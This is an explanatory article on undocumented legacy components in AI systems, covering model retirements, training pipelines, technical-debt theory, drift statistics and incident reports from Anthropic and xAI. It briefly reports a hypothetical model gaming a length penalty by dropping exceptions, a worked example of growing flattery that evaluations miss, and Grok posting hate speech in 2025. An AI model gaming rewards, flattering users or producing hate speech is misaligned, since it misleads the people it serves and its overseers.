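# Undocumented legacy components in AI systems: how behaviour drifts and why lost knowledge makes the cause hard to find

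## What an AI system inherits from its earlier versions

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of parts of different ages. The model may be a few weeks old, while the data that trained it, the code that scored its practice answers and the instructions that precede every conversation can be years older. A legacy component is a part that a company has kept from an earlier version of a system and that still affects the current one. It can be a piece of code, a setting, a dataset, a reward rule or a whole model. Most legacy components do useful work, and a company that discarded them at every release would have to rebuild the system from scratch each time. Problems arise when a component stays in use after the people who knew why it was there have left.

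Suppose a firm runs an assistant that answers tax questions. In the spring of 2024, an engineer adds a line to the code that scores the model's practice answers, so that any answer over 300 words loses points. She does this because the firm's phone app cuts off long replies, and she marks the line "temporary" because a better app is due in the summer. The new app arrives and the engineer leaves for another job, but the line stays. Two years later, customers complain that the assistant leaves out exceptions that apply to them. A colleague looking for the cause finds the line marked "temporary", but nobody at the firm can say what it was for or whether anything else now relies on it.

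The invented firm is short of institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation's members know about a system, including what they never wrote down. The line is also a small case of technical debt, the future maintenance work that a shortcut creates. A latent behaviour is something a system will do under conditions that have not yet arisen or that nobody has tested. The line's effect on complicated questions was a latent behaviour for a long time, because few customers in 2024 asked anything that needed an answer of more than 300 words.

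### The parts and how long they last

Companies publish retirement dates for their models but rarely publish anything similar for datasets or scoring code. The lifetimes below, except those for weights, are therefore estimates based on how teams use each part.

| Part | What it does | How long it tends to last | How it loses its label or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Months in a consumer product, often one to two years for paying developers, longer in storage | A retired model goes on working inside the company as a grader or a writer of examples, under the name of the job |
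| Training data | The text and other material from which a model learns | Years, since each new model reuses much of it | Teams merge and filter collections until no file shows where an item came from |
| Reward code | Scores a model's attempts during training | As long as the tasks it scores stay in use | The code holds the size of a bonus or penalty and omits the reason |
| Fine-tuning examples | Sample answers for a model to imitate | Several generations of models | The file keeps question and answer and drops the name of the model that wrote them |
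| Serving code | Passes requests to the model and returns its replies | Years, whatever model sits behind it | Old names come to point at new models |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Until someone edits them | Someone copies the text to a new place and leaves its history behind |
| Safety filters | Separate programs or small models that block or redirect requests | Until someone dares to remove them | The rule stays and the event that prompted it goes unmentioned |

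Serving code accumulates the widest variety of legacy components. It contains feature flags, which are settings that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, and dead code, which is no longer meant to run but hasn't been removed. It also contains workarounds, which hide a fault's effect without removing its cause. If someone later fixes the fault but leaves the workaround in place, the workaround makes a correction that is no longer needed and may distort the result.

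Model names can also cause confusion, because an old name may lead to a newer model. In early 2026 Google gave developers eleven days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, going by the dates in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum. One developer there expected the successor to be better at coding but found it much worse at writing, especially humour. Feldman, in *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, removed the old model from the code of Zed, a text editor for programmers, but kept its name as an alias for the successor so that users' saved settings would still work. As a result, a settings file can name one model while the requests go to another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT's business customers, in which a saved choice of "Latest"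 now leads to GPT-6, while a saved choice of GPT-5.6 Sol is unchanged.

Anthropic has taken the opposite course with three old settings that control how random a reply is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, newer Claude models return an error to a program that tries to change these settings. The error breaks the program, which is a nuisance, but somebody then has to look at the line of code that caused it.

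Written instructions also become outdated. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its store of reusable prompts and told developers to move the text into their own application code. Such a move preserves the wording but loses the record of who changed which sentence, unless the developer transfers that too. OpenAI has also had to update its own rules. It had been selling reasoning models since 2024, and in August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models" from its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements by the aggregator Releasebot.

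### Models leave and pipelines stay

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT 174 days later, on 14 October, according to elbalad.news' Arabic-language report *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). Releasebot also gives the withdrawal date. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers kept access through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call the model. According to the Arabic report, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had to change workspace defaults, saved model settings, managed configurations, custom agents, scheduled tasks and any script that calls GPT-5.5 by name before the deadline. Otherwise, these would have stayed in place after the model they were set up for was withdrawn.

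It is not unusual for a consumer product to offer a model for only six months. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI set a target retirement date there of 23 December. Developers can use models for longer through an API. Judging by the dates in the models' names, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 on its API for exactly a year and Claude Haiku 3 for a little over two.

A pipeline is the chain of data, code and settings from which a company makes one model after another, and it is replaced more slowly than the models are. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, as the company's first model to combine the "Codex + GPT-5 training stacks". A training stack is, roughly, the software and methods behind a line of models, so both stacks must have been older than the model. One month later OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, which incorporated the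 coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it has announced that GPT-5.3-Codex will leave the API on 1 April 2027. OpenAI's list of retirements covers models, features and API functions but has no entry for a training stack.

Outsiders cannot check how old the oldest part of such a stack is, but the pace of releases gives a hint. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The two may have been developed in parallel, but no team rebuilds its data and scoring code in a week, so the second model very probably came from much the same materials as the first.

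Companies occasionally record exactly what a new model inherits from an earlier one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does this for its chat template, the fixed set of markers a program puts around a conversation before the model reads it. The paper names two changes from the previous Nemotron-Cascade's template: the developers removed a pair of tags that had switched step-by-step reasoning on and off, and they now switch it off by inserting an empty reasoning block. The rest of the template is a documented legacy component, carried over from the earlier model.

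When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers also lose every version they fine-tuned from it. They still have the training examples, and will probably use them to fine-tune the next model.

### How an old model's output enters a new one

After a first, general stage of training on very large amounts of text, developers shape a model's conduct in further stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a question q with an answer r, and training adjusts the weights θ so as to make this quantity as small as possible, in the standard form that *AdaR* (2025) gives:

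L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(r | q) ]

Here π_θ(r | q) is the probability the model assigns to answer r given question q, and E is the average over all the examples. The quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the examples word for word. The formula doesn't represent why an answer is good. Every word contributes to the total, so an answer's facts, length and odd phrasing all affect it. The SFT examples in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, role-playing and safety, among other fields, so a habit that runs through the examples can reappear in many kinds of task.

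In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not require example answers. The score, called the reward signal, may be 1 for a mathematics problem if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers may or may not score that text as well. Training does not protect behaviour that the score omits. For example, the tax firm's model learns from the penalty to stop before 300 words, and it can easily do this by cutting exceptions.

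Developers often combine the two methods through rejection sampling. One model writes many answers, a filter discards the bad ones, and the rest become SFT examples for the same model or another one. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes the usual filter, which keeps an attempt if its final answer matches the known correct one. In that work, each model wrote one solution per problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the filter kept between 4,000 and 7,000 solutions per model, depending on how capable the model was. Because such a filter checks only the final answer, it can keep solutions that contain verbal tics or errors that cancel out.

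*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. The developers first trained a model by RL, then had it write four attempts at each question in a large pool. They filtered the attempts on three criteria and kept about one million. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model from before the RL training on those examples, and used the result as the starting point for a second round of RL. The resulting model did not inherit the first RL model's weights, but it could have inherited its habits through the examples.

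A model can be trained on the output of another company's model. *Marathoner* (2026) ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 53,000 tasks using three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw), then trained Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful runs. Anyone who later wants to explain an odd behaviour in the resulting model has to search its model lineage, the chain of earlier models, datasets and training steps that led to it, which in this case involves at least two companies.

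A small number of examples can have a large effect. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two versions of the model GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 examples of the model's own writing. The version trained on filtered examples averaged 0.421 over five benchmarks, while the version trained on unfiltered examples averaged 0.205. On one benchmark, the scores were 0.618 with filtering and 0.090 without it. This is a good argument for filtering, but the comparison covers only ability, so it doesn't show whether the filtered examples also pass on habits that no benchmark measures.

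The tax firm's line can therefore still affect answers after it is deleted. Suppose the colleague removes it in 2026. By then, the model trained with it has written thousands of examples, nearly all of them short, and the next model learns from those. Its answers stay short even though no code penalises long ones any more, so searching the code doesn't reveal the cause.

### Drift, data drift and deliberate updates

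Users often notice that a system has changed but cannot tell what kind of change it was. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what a system does, across releases or over time, that nobody decided to make. For example, the tax assistant's answers might get a few words shorter with each new model because each model learns from the one before. Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, if a government passes a new tax law and customers ask about it, the assistant's accuracy might drop even though its weights have not changed.

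A deliberate update has an author and a date. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. It announced the change but kept the model's name, so a user who missed the notice could easily have mistaken the new manner for drift. Earlier that month, on 10 January, OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, which it restored on 4 February. Drift is harder to trace than a mistake like this, partly because it has no start date to look up.

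Outside researchers need the old model for comparison to tell these changes apart, and they lose access to it when the developer retires it. Anthropic considers this loss one of the downsides of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the weights long term, but that does not give outsiders access to them.

### Missing records and unread ones

A component is undocumented if no record explains it, and documented but unread if a record exists but the people who need it have not seen it. An engineer with a misbehaving system may be unable to tell which is the case. A search can turn up an unread record. If no record exists, she has to ask whoever built the component, if that person can still be reached, or remove it and see what changes.

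Many cases fall in between. The word "temporary" was a partial record, which showed the colleague that someone had meant to remove the line but gave no reason. Tools that track changes to code record what changed, who changed it and when, but how well they record the reason depends on what the author wrote. Feldman did give a reason, and a Zed user puzzled by a change of tone could find it if he thought to look in the editor's change history.

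Sometimes a system's instructions survive in full, but only one person knows their purpose. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with saved instructions, which one employee can write and others can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* gave 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs in the affected business workspaces. They advised administrators to prepare by identifying the GPTs' creators and the users who need them, even though the instructions were already saved. The same notes recommend shared tasks, which several colleagues can edit, because upkeep then "doesn't depend on one person".

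### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain how an old part might alter a new system, but not how often this happens. Incident reports, which companies write after a failure, show that it has happened at least once and usually how. They cover only faults that somebody found, traced and chose to publish, which favours faults with short histories. The faults that AI laboratories have documented mostly lasted days to months. Those that lasted years come from older software, so expecting AI systems to have such long-lasting faults is an inference, though a reasonable one.

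In a controlled experiment, researchers plant a trait or fault themselves, so they know the cause. They can then run a blind audit, in which investigators look for the planted behaviour without knowing what it is. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. Measurements of deployed models show how far behaviour changed between two dates but seldom why, because the people measuring cannot see the pipeline. Studies of staff turnover address the loss of knowledge most directly, but most concern organisations other than AI laboratories, and how far they apply depends on how similar the work is.

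## Theory: why old parts change behaviour and small changes go unseen

The tax firm's 300-word penalty stayed the same for two years, but it did more harm as customers' questions became harder. Software engineers were explaining cases like this long before chatbots existed. Their work explains how an unchanged part can alter a system that has changed around it, and why the people in charge can no longer say what the part is for, but not why nobody notices the change as it happens. Part of the reason is statistical, since a behaviour can grow too little in any one release to be detected and still become common after a dozen.

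### Parts that do not change alone

In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually rewrite the function that calculates postage without changing the one that prints the label. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning weakens this separation between parts. A model learns from all its inputs together, so a change in one input alters how much the model relies on the others. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to changes in training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data.

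Suppose the tax firm adds a bonus in 2025 for answers that quote the relevant section of the tax code. Quotations make answers longer, and the old penalty still starts at 300 words, so the model leaves out more exceptions to make room. The engineer who added the bonus has made the penalty's effect worse without changing the penalty, which she may not know exists.

Sculley and colleagues give an example with product numbers. A company moves to a new numbering scheme and, to ease the transition, feeds both the old and the new numbers to its model, which continues to rely on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers because it looks like a leftover, and the predictions for those products get worse. Standard tools can list every piece of code that uses a given function, but similar tools for data are much rarer, so that person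 had no easy way to check whether anything still used the old numbers.

Training can also build in a workaround that nobody wrote. If an input has always been too high, the model learns to compensate, and its predictions get worse when somebody corrects the input without retraining the model.

Teams sometimes build this kind of compensation on purpose. A team that has a model for one problem can handle a slightly different problem by training a small second model to adjust the first one's output. It may then add a third to adjust the second, which creates a correction cascade. Suppose the tax firm's main model underestimates deductions, so the firm adds a second model that raises them for self-employed customers, and later a third that adjusts the second's estimates for farmers. If an engineer then fixes the main model, the estimates for self-employed customers will be too high and those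 for farmers will be wrong as well. A team can reach a deadlock where improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

An undeclared consumer is a program or team that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. The tax assistant might log a confidence score with each answer, and someone in customer service might write a script that books a phone call whenever the score is below 0.5. If the model's developers later change the scale of the score, the number of calls could double or fall to zero, and the developers would have no reason to suspect their own change. A team that trains a new model on an old model's saved answers is also an undeclared consumer unless it tells the old model's developers.

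Dead experimental codepaths are unused branches of code that engineers added to try out an idea. Adding a branch to the live program, with a flag to turn it on, takes little work because nothing around it needs rebuilding. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Each flag is either on or off, so n independent flags allow 2ⁿ configurations, or 1,048,576 for twenty flags. At one second per test, a team would need about twelve days to try them all, and about 34 years for thirty flags.

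In practice, a team can often test fewer combinations, since some flags rule others out and a fault rarely depends on all of them. For twenty flags, eight well-chosen runs are enough to cover all four combinations of every pair. However, those runs can miss a fault that appears only when three flags have particular settings. A latent behaviour in old code may well depend on three or more flags, because ordinary use would probably have exposed anything simpler.

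"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) draws on its ten authors' experience at Google. It reports no measurements, such as counts of dead branches or undeclared consumers, and does not compare systems with and without them. It also gives no data for its estimate that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system.

Entanglement has some experimental support. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) built a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances by comparing images from two cameras, and other models used its estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to work with it. One car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, and another's fell from 33.64 to 32.78, probably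 because the new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were.

One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new distance model, although the researchers tested it only on people within 20 metres. Its training had included people further away, and the new model gave noisier outlines of them. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby people, the new model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. A second pedestrian detector, trained on people at all distances, scored almost the same with either distance model. The experiment covered only one system, so it cannot show how common such losses are, and the losses for cars were small. It does show that retraining every model that depends on an improved one is not always enough.

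Wu and colleagues also analysed possible causes of these losses. An improved model may get better at cases that are irrelevant to the next model, or its output may be too complicated for the next model to use. The next model may also need more training examples than it has. When two models feed a third, their errors may cancel out, so correcting one exposes the other. In an image-captioning system described in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), better output from one component similarly did not guarantee better captions.

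### What the makers know

Entanglement is easier to manage while someone remembers how the parts fit together. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that this knowledge belongs to people and that no document can fully capture it. He called it a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur considered the programmers' theory of how the program deals with some part of the world to be the main product of programming, and the documents to be secondary.

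A programmer with the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is, and can judge how best to change it when the world changes. The engineer at the tax firm could have done this for her penalty. Naur held that a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in all these respects. To judge a change, a programmer must see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he thought that nobody could state rules for such resemblances, any more than for the likeness between two faces.

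His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and the first group's personal advice, but in several major cases it still proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it ineffective.

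Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge, and could not think of any other documents that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

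Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program continues to run and produce useful results. The death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and recommended that a new team normally discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. A company could follow that advice for a reward rule, but hardly for a dataset that took years to collect. Naur's argument applies to what people choose, such as the size of a penalty or the data they leave out. It doesn't apply directly to a model's weights, because nobody writes them and so nobody ever had a theory of them in his sense.

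One objection is that good records and tests recover most of what a departing programmer knows. *Software Aging* (1994) reports a case that supports this. Parnas, a software engineer then at McMaster University in Canada, asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. He did not ask for repairs, but the student had to study each routine closely and suggested some changes, after which the program worked again. In Naur's terms, they had revived a dead program without its author. This was only one program, though, and Parnas does not give its size. Getting a program to work may also be easier than finding out why each part is there. Parnas also warned that documentation written after a product has shipped is usually not very accurate.

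Naur's compiler example is also weaker than it first appears, because the documents discussed at length the facilities that the second group failed to use. The group had the knowledge in writing but had not absorbed it, and better organised documents might have helped. Naur could reply that knowing which page matters is part of the theory. Barn and Clark, who re-examined his paper in light of modern practice, agreed that the theory should come first and called for new tools to support it.

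For many legacy components, the missing knowledge is probably simple. If the engineer at the tax firm had written "The phone app cuts off replies over 300 words. Delete this line when the new app arrives," her colleague could have removed the line in a minute. An automatic test that failed as soon as the app could show longer replies would have been even better, because nobody would have needed to find the note. Naur is more convincing about changes that nobody foresaw. For example, no note written in 2024 would have settled whether a length limit is still safe once the assistant starts to advise on disputes with the tax office.

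### Ageing software

Parnas described two causes of software ageing. The first is that owners do not update a program as its users' needs change. A program he wrote in 1960 would still have done its job perfectly on the right machine, but nobody would have wanted to use it. The second, which he called "ignorant surgery", is that people change a program without understanding its original design. After many such changes, neither they nor the original designers understand the program. Both causes can affect the same legacy component. The tax firm's penalty became outdated because nobody updated it, and the engineer who added the bonus for quotations performed ignorant surgery because he or she did not know about the penalty.

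Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* offers a reason why a program that has worked well for a long time may suddenly misbehave. Every program that deals with the real world rests on assumptions about it, some of them unstated. As the world changes, more of these assumptions become false, and nobody can predict what will happen when the program relies on a false one. This reasoning underlies the seventh of Lehman's eight laws, which is that users will see a program's quality decline unless its owners maintain it rigorously and adapt it to changing conditions. The first law is that a program in use needs continual change, and the second is that change makes it more complex unless somebody works to prevent this.

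The term "laws" overstates the evidence for them. They grew out of a study of IBM's OS/360 operating system, and Lehman acknowledged that he had looked at about five systems, with some twenty data points at best. He did not claim to have derived the laws statistically.

Later studies partly support these laws. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight on 705 releases of nine open-source programs. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The other six laws, including the one about declining quality, either failed for some programs or depended on how the researchers defined the terms. *Does Code Decay* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1998) studied more than fifteen years of changes to a telephone switching system's software and found "mixed but on the whole persuasive" evidence of decay. Software often becomes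 harder to work with as it ages, but its age alone is a poor guide to whether this has happened.

### The arithmetic of unseen drift

Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers flatter the customer, and that this share grows by a tenth with each release. If the original is release 0, the share at release k is:

pₖ = 0.02 × 1.1ᵏ

The developers put 1,000 prompts to every release and count the flattering answers. To judge whether two releases really differ or whether chance could explain the gap, they can calculate a standard score:

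z = (p_b − p_a) / √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) / n )

Here p_a and p_b are the shares in the earlier and later release, p̄ is their average, and n is the number of prompts given to each release. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance would produce. By convention, testers treat a gap as real if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 5% of comparisons between identical releases.

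From release 0 to release 1, the expected number of flattering answers rises from 20 to 22. The average share is 0.021, so:

z = 0.002 / √( 2 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.31

The same calculation for later releases gives these results:

| Release | Share of flattering answers | z against the previous release | z against release 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.34 | 0.98 |
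| 5 | 3.2% | 0.38 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 4.7% | 0.46 | 3.37 |
| 12 | 6.3% | 0.54 | 4.80 |

By release 12 the assistant flatters customers three times as often as it did in release 0, but no comparison between consecutive releases gives a score close to 1.96. A comparison with release 0 first exceeds 1.96 at release 6. To get a score of 1.96 for the change from release 0 to release 1, the developers would need about 39,500 prompts for each release, and they would still miss the change about half the time.

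This is the argument for a fixed baseline, an old release that developers compare with every later one. The comparison requires no more prompts per release than they already use. Testing for a trend across all releases would find the drift slightly sooner, but it also depends on keeping the early results.

The table shows the scores the developers would get on average, and any single result may be higher or lower by chance. A score above 1.96 is only slightly more likely than not at release 6, but almost certain at release 12. The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that each release is tested on a new random sample of the same kinds of question. If the developers reuse the 1,000 prompts, they should compare the answers prompt by prompt, which may reveal the drift earlier. Real drift is also unlikely to be as steady as a tenth per release.

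The developers must also count flattery the same way every time. Many companies use a model to grade the answers, and if they replace that model halfway through, an apparent change in the assistant may come from the new grader. They can check by having the new grader mark the old answers, if they kept them.

The calculation also assumes that somebody thought to count flattery. A company that tracks 200 habits with a threshold of 1.96 should expect about ten false alarms per release even if nothing has changed. Raising the threshold to about 3.66 reduces the chance of any false alarm at a given release to roughly 5%, but delays detection of the flattery from release 6 to release 10. If the company tracks fewer habits, it may miss the one that is growing. Keeping release 0 itself, as well as its results, helps because developers who suspect a new habit years later can still test the old release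 for it.

### Which old release to keep

Statisticians who study drug trials call a similar problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, small losses can add up to a large one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured the share of ill patients that the software detected and the share of healthy patients that it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

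In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under a rule that compared each update only with the last approved version, the losses built up, and the final version was significantly worse than the first on both measures. Rules that compared each update with all previously approved versions limited the decline.

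In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing each update only with the first version worked about as badly as approving everything, because after the first fifteen rounds, updates could get much worse and still beat that version. Comparing each update only with the last approved version, which had failed in the earlier simulation, gave the best average quality here.

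A fixed baseline would work better for developers who look for change in either direction than it did for Feng and colleagues' rule, because they would also notice improvements. But if release 0 is the only baseline, a system that has improved a great deal and then regains some of its old faults still looks improved. It is therefore safer to keep release 0 and add a later release as another baseline whenever the system has clearly improved. Each extra comparison adds to the chance of a false result. One of Feng and colleagues' rules limits this risk with a budget that holds the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any stretch of fifteen rounds.

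They designed these rules for a stable population of patients and advise against relying on them if data drift keeps changing which of two versions is better, because old results then no longer show which version will do better next.

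## Incident reports: old code and settings in running systems

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. A few who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others received code with obvious errors. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the software that runs its models. One of them had probably been there for months, but a workaround for a different problem had hidden it.

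### Anthropic: a workaround that hid a second fault

Anthropic's engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains the faults. The old fault concerned how Claude picks its words. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving code picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the code should always pick the most probable token.

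Before picking a token, the code discards unlikely ones, which would occasionally produce nonsense. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires the leading tokens in order, and sorting them is slow because each model is spread over tens of chips or more. An operation named top-k speeds this up by finding only the k most probable tokens.

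Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The capital of France is", and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.05, "a" 0.02 and "located" 0.01. With k = 3, an exact top-k returns "Paris", "the" and "a". An approximate top-k is faster but is sometimes wrong. A common method divides the tokens into bins and keeps only the most probable one in each. If "a" is in the same bin as "the", it drops out and "located" may take its place, which hardly matters. "Paris" should never drop out, because it is the most probable token in any bin. Anthropic used an approximate top-k on TPUs, Google's chips for AI, because it was much faster there.

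In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps two or three significant digits, while the relevant part of the TPU works in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. The compiler therefore converted some of the calculations to 32 bits to save time, which a setting that is on by default allows.

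Such a mismatch can drop the most probable token. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, and a later step keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the later step uses the 16-bit format, its value for the same probability is 0.4004, so it drops the token.

The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed its cause. However, another fault in the compiler made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong tokens for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The workaround had been hiding this fault too, by accident.

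Once exposed, the fault was difficult to study. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result changed with the operations that ran before or after the top-k, and with whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, nine or ten days after deploying it. It reversed the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the same fault. The engineers could not reproduce the fault in Claude Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

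Anthropic's engineers knew why they had added their workaround, unlike the tax firm's colleague, who did not know why the 300-word penalty existed. They had also found the cause of the problem the workaround addressed. But the workaround had a second effect that even the engineers who wrote it had never known about, so better notes would not have helped. Running the new code with and without the workaround might have revealed this effect, but only if the tests happened to include a batch size that triggered the fault.

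The approximate top-k is a clearer example of a legacy component. The engineers had avoided the exact version because it was much slower, but while investigating they found that this was no longer true. Anthropic does not say when or why this changed. The company switched to the exact version and accepted a minor loss of efficiency. If someone had measured the speeds again before August, Anthropic could have switched earlier, and removing the workaround would probably have done no harm.

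### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the cause

Two newer faults overlapped with this one. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spreads requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The second fault, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, was a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August and withdrew on 2 September.

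During the last week of August, three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates across several models and platforms, which looked to the engineers like random decline. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the surge with that day's routine change.

Anthropic also blamed its evaluations, which were too noisy to show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong answer. The arithmetic from the theory of unseen drift applies here too. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and sending a request to the wrong server spoils half of the otherwise correct answers. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the expected score drops from 80% to 79.68%. The standard score for that gap is about 0.18, far below the 1.96 that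 testers look for. The misrouting would also affect the test only if the test ran on the live servers, where Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty replies.

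Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the whole account, but parts of it can be checked. The company published some of the code and gave the compiler's developers a short program that reproduces the top-k fault. It gave a figure for the requests sent to the wrong servers, but not for the replies spoiled by the top-k fault.

### xAI: retired instructions in a live prompt

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot off X the same day. Later that week it blamed "deprecated code", meaning code that engineers have declared obsolete but may not have deleted.

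Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before a request reaches Grok. The update unintentionally added old instructions to the ones Grok was already following. Staff noticed the offensive replies the next morning, and the bot ran with the extra instructions for 16 hours. The company said the underlying model was not involved.

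xAI looked for the instructions responsible by running ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see what changes. It blamed three of the eleven lines. One told Grok to speak plainly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Matching the tone of a thread is harmless when the thread is friendly, but leads to more hate speech when the thread is full of it. If xAI's account is right, this behaviour was latent and became visible when the old text was used again.

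xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the holiday weekend of 4 July, the company added lines to the published system prompt. They told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) adds that such claims had to be substantiated. None of the three lines that xAI later blamed came from this deliberate change. Yet the company removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the published prompt on the evening of 8 July, according to Techyes, a site that carries technology news. This suggests that somebody at xAI suspected the new line too.

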